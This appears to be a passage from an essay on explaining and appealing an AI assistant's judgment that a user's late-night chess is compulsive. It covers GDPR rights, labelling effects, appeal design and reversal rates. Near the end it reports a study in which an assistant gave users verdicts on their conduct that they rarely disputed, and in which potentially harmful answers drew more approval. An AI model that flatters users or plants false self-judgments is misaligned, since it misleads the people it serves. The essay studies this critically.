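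The "principles" used on Dana's data could well include the norm. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual. A company could tell Dana about the two late nights and plausibly claim to have complied, without revealing what it counts as compulsive. The ruling concerns decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, so it probably doesn't apply to a muted invitation.

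Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more generously. They argue that a person's right to express a point of view supports a right to submit new evidence, and that the right to an explanation could let the person test the model with other inputs and learn how much the outputs of equally good models differ. Even if courts accepted this reading, which they present as an arguable interpretation, it would help Dana show that the company had misapplied its definition but would add no new way to challenge the definition itself.

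### Explanations that teach evasion

A company may object that users could use an explanation such as "two late nights a week" to avoid detection. Huang and Grote accept that people who understand a model can manipulate its inputs, and add that privileged people are usually best able to do so. They offer an argument rather than data, but economists have observed the effect elsewhere.

Colombia used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found that when local officials received the formula, scores suddenly began to bunch just below the eligibility cut-off. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians caused much of it. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone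 use. Rules designed to account for manipulation worked better than ordinary ones.

The Kenyan experiment is closer to Dana's case because it concerned everyday behaviour on a phone. But both groups stood to gain money, and a false welfare claim takes money from other people. An unwilling Dana who hides her games mostly harms herself, and if she cuts down to two nights, the assistant has achieved its aim. She also doesn't need an explanation to evade the assistant, since she can use another phone.

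The risk of evasion is therefore a fair reason to hide exact thresholds from her, or to show them only to the reviewer, but a weak reason to hide the norm. If she knows that the assistant compares her play with her own bedtime, she might be tempted to delete the bedtime at 12:40, but the cooling-off period in her goal profile already prevents this.

### Being told that one is addicted

An explanation may also change how Dana sees herself. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 Instagram users whether they were addicted. Eighteen per cent agreed at least somewhat, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In an experiment with 824 other users, getting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it and blame themselves more.

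A label can do harm beyond that of the habit itself. Joshua Grubbs and colleagues (2015) followed about a hundred students and found that those who thought they were addicted to internet pornography were more distressed a year later, after allowing for how much they watched and how distressed they had been at the start. The study was observational, so something else, such as moral disapproval of pornography, may have caused both the belief and the distress.

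Even an implied label can change how people see themselves. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek (2016) showed people advertisements that they believed a company had chosen for them because of their browsing. They began to see themselves as the kind of person the advertisement implied, as long as that description bore some relation to their past behaviour. Dana might likewise draw conclusions about herself from a bedtime message that she knew was meant for her.

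Some evidence points the other way. Helen Ruddock and colleagues (2016) gave people false feedback about their tendency to food addiction. Those told they had scored high ate less in a taste test soon afterwards than those told they had scored low. The label might therefore get Dana to bed tonight while making her doubt that she can manage without the assistant. The experiments measured feelings, intentions or how much people ate on one occasion, shortly after a single message, so they can't show the effect of months of such messages.

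The assistant can reduce the risk by describing how Dana's play conflicts with the bedtime she set, instead of labelling her. It might write, "You set a midnight bedtime and played past one on four nights last week, so I've stopped treating those games as something you enjoy." This tells her what the assistant observed, which standard it applied and what it changed as a result. A vaguer phrase, such as "late-night usage pattern", would also spare her feelings but would give her nothing to dispute.

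### Who appeals

Many people with a grievance never appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, most of whom were on platforms that allowed appeals against the removal of content. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal hadn't known how, and others had expected no reply. Those who did appeal complained of missing instructions, getting no reply and having no person to talk to.

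Myers West found her respondents through a website that collected complaints about online censorship, so they were probably more willing to appeal than most users. They had also lost a post, which is easier to notice than a muted invitation. The appeal rate among users affected by muted invitations would therefore be unlikely to come close to half.

Making an appeal slightly harder deters many people. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members, where volunteer moderators decide whether to lift bans. Over four months in 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly chose 442 of them to receive a form they had to complete before any moderator would see the appeal. The form took a median of just under five minutes, and 131 people (30 per cent) completed it.

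The moderators granted 42 appeals in that group and 48 among the 438 users who did not have to fill in a form. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mainly put off people with insincere or abusive appeals. Users whose first message resembled previously successful appeals were more likely to finish the form, and abusive appeals fell by 91 per cent. Moderators also answered 80 per cent of the appeals that reached them, compared with 60 per cent without the form.

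The success rates were 9.5 and 11 per cent, but a rough calculation from samples of this size suggests that the form could have lowered the rate by as much as 5.5 points or raised it by as much as 2.5. Users may therefore have lost up to half of the appeals they would otherwise have won. About two thirds of the people whose appeals were not abusive also gave up.

It would also work badly for Dana. The form asked users to describe the rule they had broken and how they might behave differently in future, because the moderators wanted to see reflection. One moderator said that a user who knew the guidelines and was willing to follow them had done enough. Successful appeals were therefore often credible apologies. If Dana's form asked how she planned to change her evenings, it would suit her if she played unwillingly and accepted the label, but she would have nothing truthful to write if she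 was content with her playing.

In the pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed an early version of the form wrote that they didn't know why they had lost access, although the message announcing the ban had given a reason. The researchers then made users copy the reason into the form. Dana's assistant could similarly put its norm at the top of the appeal form, where she would read it just before she replied.

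### Whether a fair process feels fair

In an online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested whether different appeal designs made participants see an automated moderation decision as more fair, accountable and trustworthy, and feel more in control. No design did better than offering no appeal. As Atreja and colleagues point out, the scenarios were hypothetical and nothing the participants wrote could change the unfavourable outcome. So although the experiment is a good test of appeals that always fail, its results are a poor guide to appeals that sometimes succeed.

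In their appeals, many participants disputed the particular decision, but some objected to content moderation itself or to having a machine do it. Dana's complaint that her hobbies are none of the assistant's business is a similar objection, and a form with boxes only for factual errors would leave her no place to make it.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result from 267 people who judged an imaginary loan decision. Explanations made participants think the applicant had received fairer information, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight improved perceived fairness. The study measured impressions of fairness rather than the accuracy of decisions, so it doesn't show that Dana can do without a human reviewer. A company could improve such impressions with a courteous explanation and an appeal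 process that corrects few mistakes.

### What reversal rates can show

Reversal rates come closer to measuring correction. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must let users complain about moderation decisions. The European Commission has reported that users contested about 165 million decisions this way and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or roughly 30 per cent. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

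These rates don't show how often the original decisions were wrong. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platform. Many of those were default rulings, which it made because the platform had not supplied the disputed post. People who go to an outside body are also likely to have better cases than those who give up.

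Dana would learn little about her own chances from the same figures. A reviewer can compare a deleted post with a published rule, but has no equivalent text to read for a compulsion classification. British gambling disputes are less relevant than they sound, because the existing dispute bodies mostly decide contractual complaints, such as a refusal to pay out winnings. In 2023 the government proposed an ombudsman partly because customers had no comparable route for complaints that a company had failed to protect them. Even those complaints usually come from people who think the company intervened too little.

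Appeals can have a high success rate even when many mistakes go uncorrected. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 6,500 people, of whom 4,900 were not compulsive. Suppose 5 per cent of everyone flagged appeals, and the reviewer reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Then 196 of the 245 wrongly flagged users who appeal win, as do 16 of the 80 compulsive users who appeal, by mistake. The company can truthfully report that 65 per cent of appeals succeed, even though 4,704 of the 4,900 wrong flags remain.

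Raising the share of users who appeal would correct far more mistakes than improving the reviewer. If the reviewer never made a mistake, the number of corrected flags would rise from 196 to 245. If the reviewer stayed the same but 20 per cent of users appealed, the number would rise to 784.

A successful challenge may not correct the mistake, either. Pi and colleagues advise people who win a challenge to an AI system to keep pressing until the promised change is made. They mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not complied with fines under the GDPR and has no European assets for regulators to seize. If Dana wins her appeal, she should check a week later that her friend's invitations are arriving.

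### People who accept a wrong label

Some people who never appeal will have accepted a label that doesn't fit them. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students identical personality profiles but told them each profile was individual. On average, the students rated their profile's accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. An explanation such as "You sometimes find it hard to stop once you have started playing" would fit nearly everybody who enjoys a game.

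*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of similar deference in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers used another AI model to identify conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in some areas, occurring in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those on health and wellness.

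In the conversations that raised concerns about value judgments, users typically asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer. The verdicts were most often about other people, such as calling a partner "toxic", but many were about the user's own conduct. Dana's question, "do I have a problem with chess?", asks for the same kind of verdict.

Disagreement was rare partly because of how the researchers chose the conversations. Their rating scale counted a case as more serious when the user relied on the assistant's moral judgment, so users who argued were less likely to be in the group. The study also can't show how often the verdicts were wrong. But it does identify a problem for any assistant that learns from its users' reactions, because among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval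 than average. Some people acted on false beliefs they had come to hold, and most of them expressed no regret in the conversation.

Suppose Dana is content with her chess, but the assistant tells her it is compulsive. She is tired and feels guilty about an unanswered email, and the message is kind and fluent. She thanks the assistant, gives the message a thumbs-up and stops playing with her friend. The company's records now contain a flag, a thumbs-up and no appeal, just as they would if the flag had been right.

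Appeals can't reveal this mistake, because nobody affected by it appeals. The company could instead ask an outside reviewer to check a random sample of undisputed flags, with the users' permission. The reviewer should ask Dana how many nights a week she would like to play, whether she had ever tried to cut down before the assistant raised the subject, and what she misses. These questions are better than asking whether she is compulsive, since she would now say yes.
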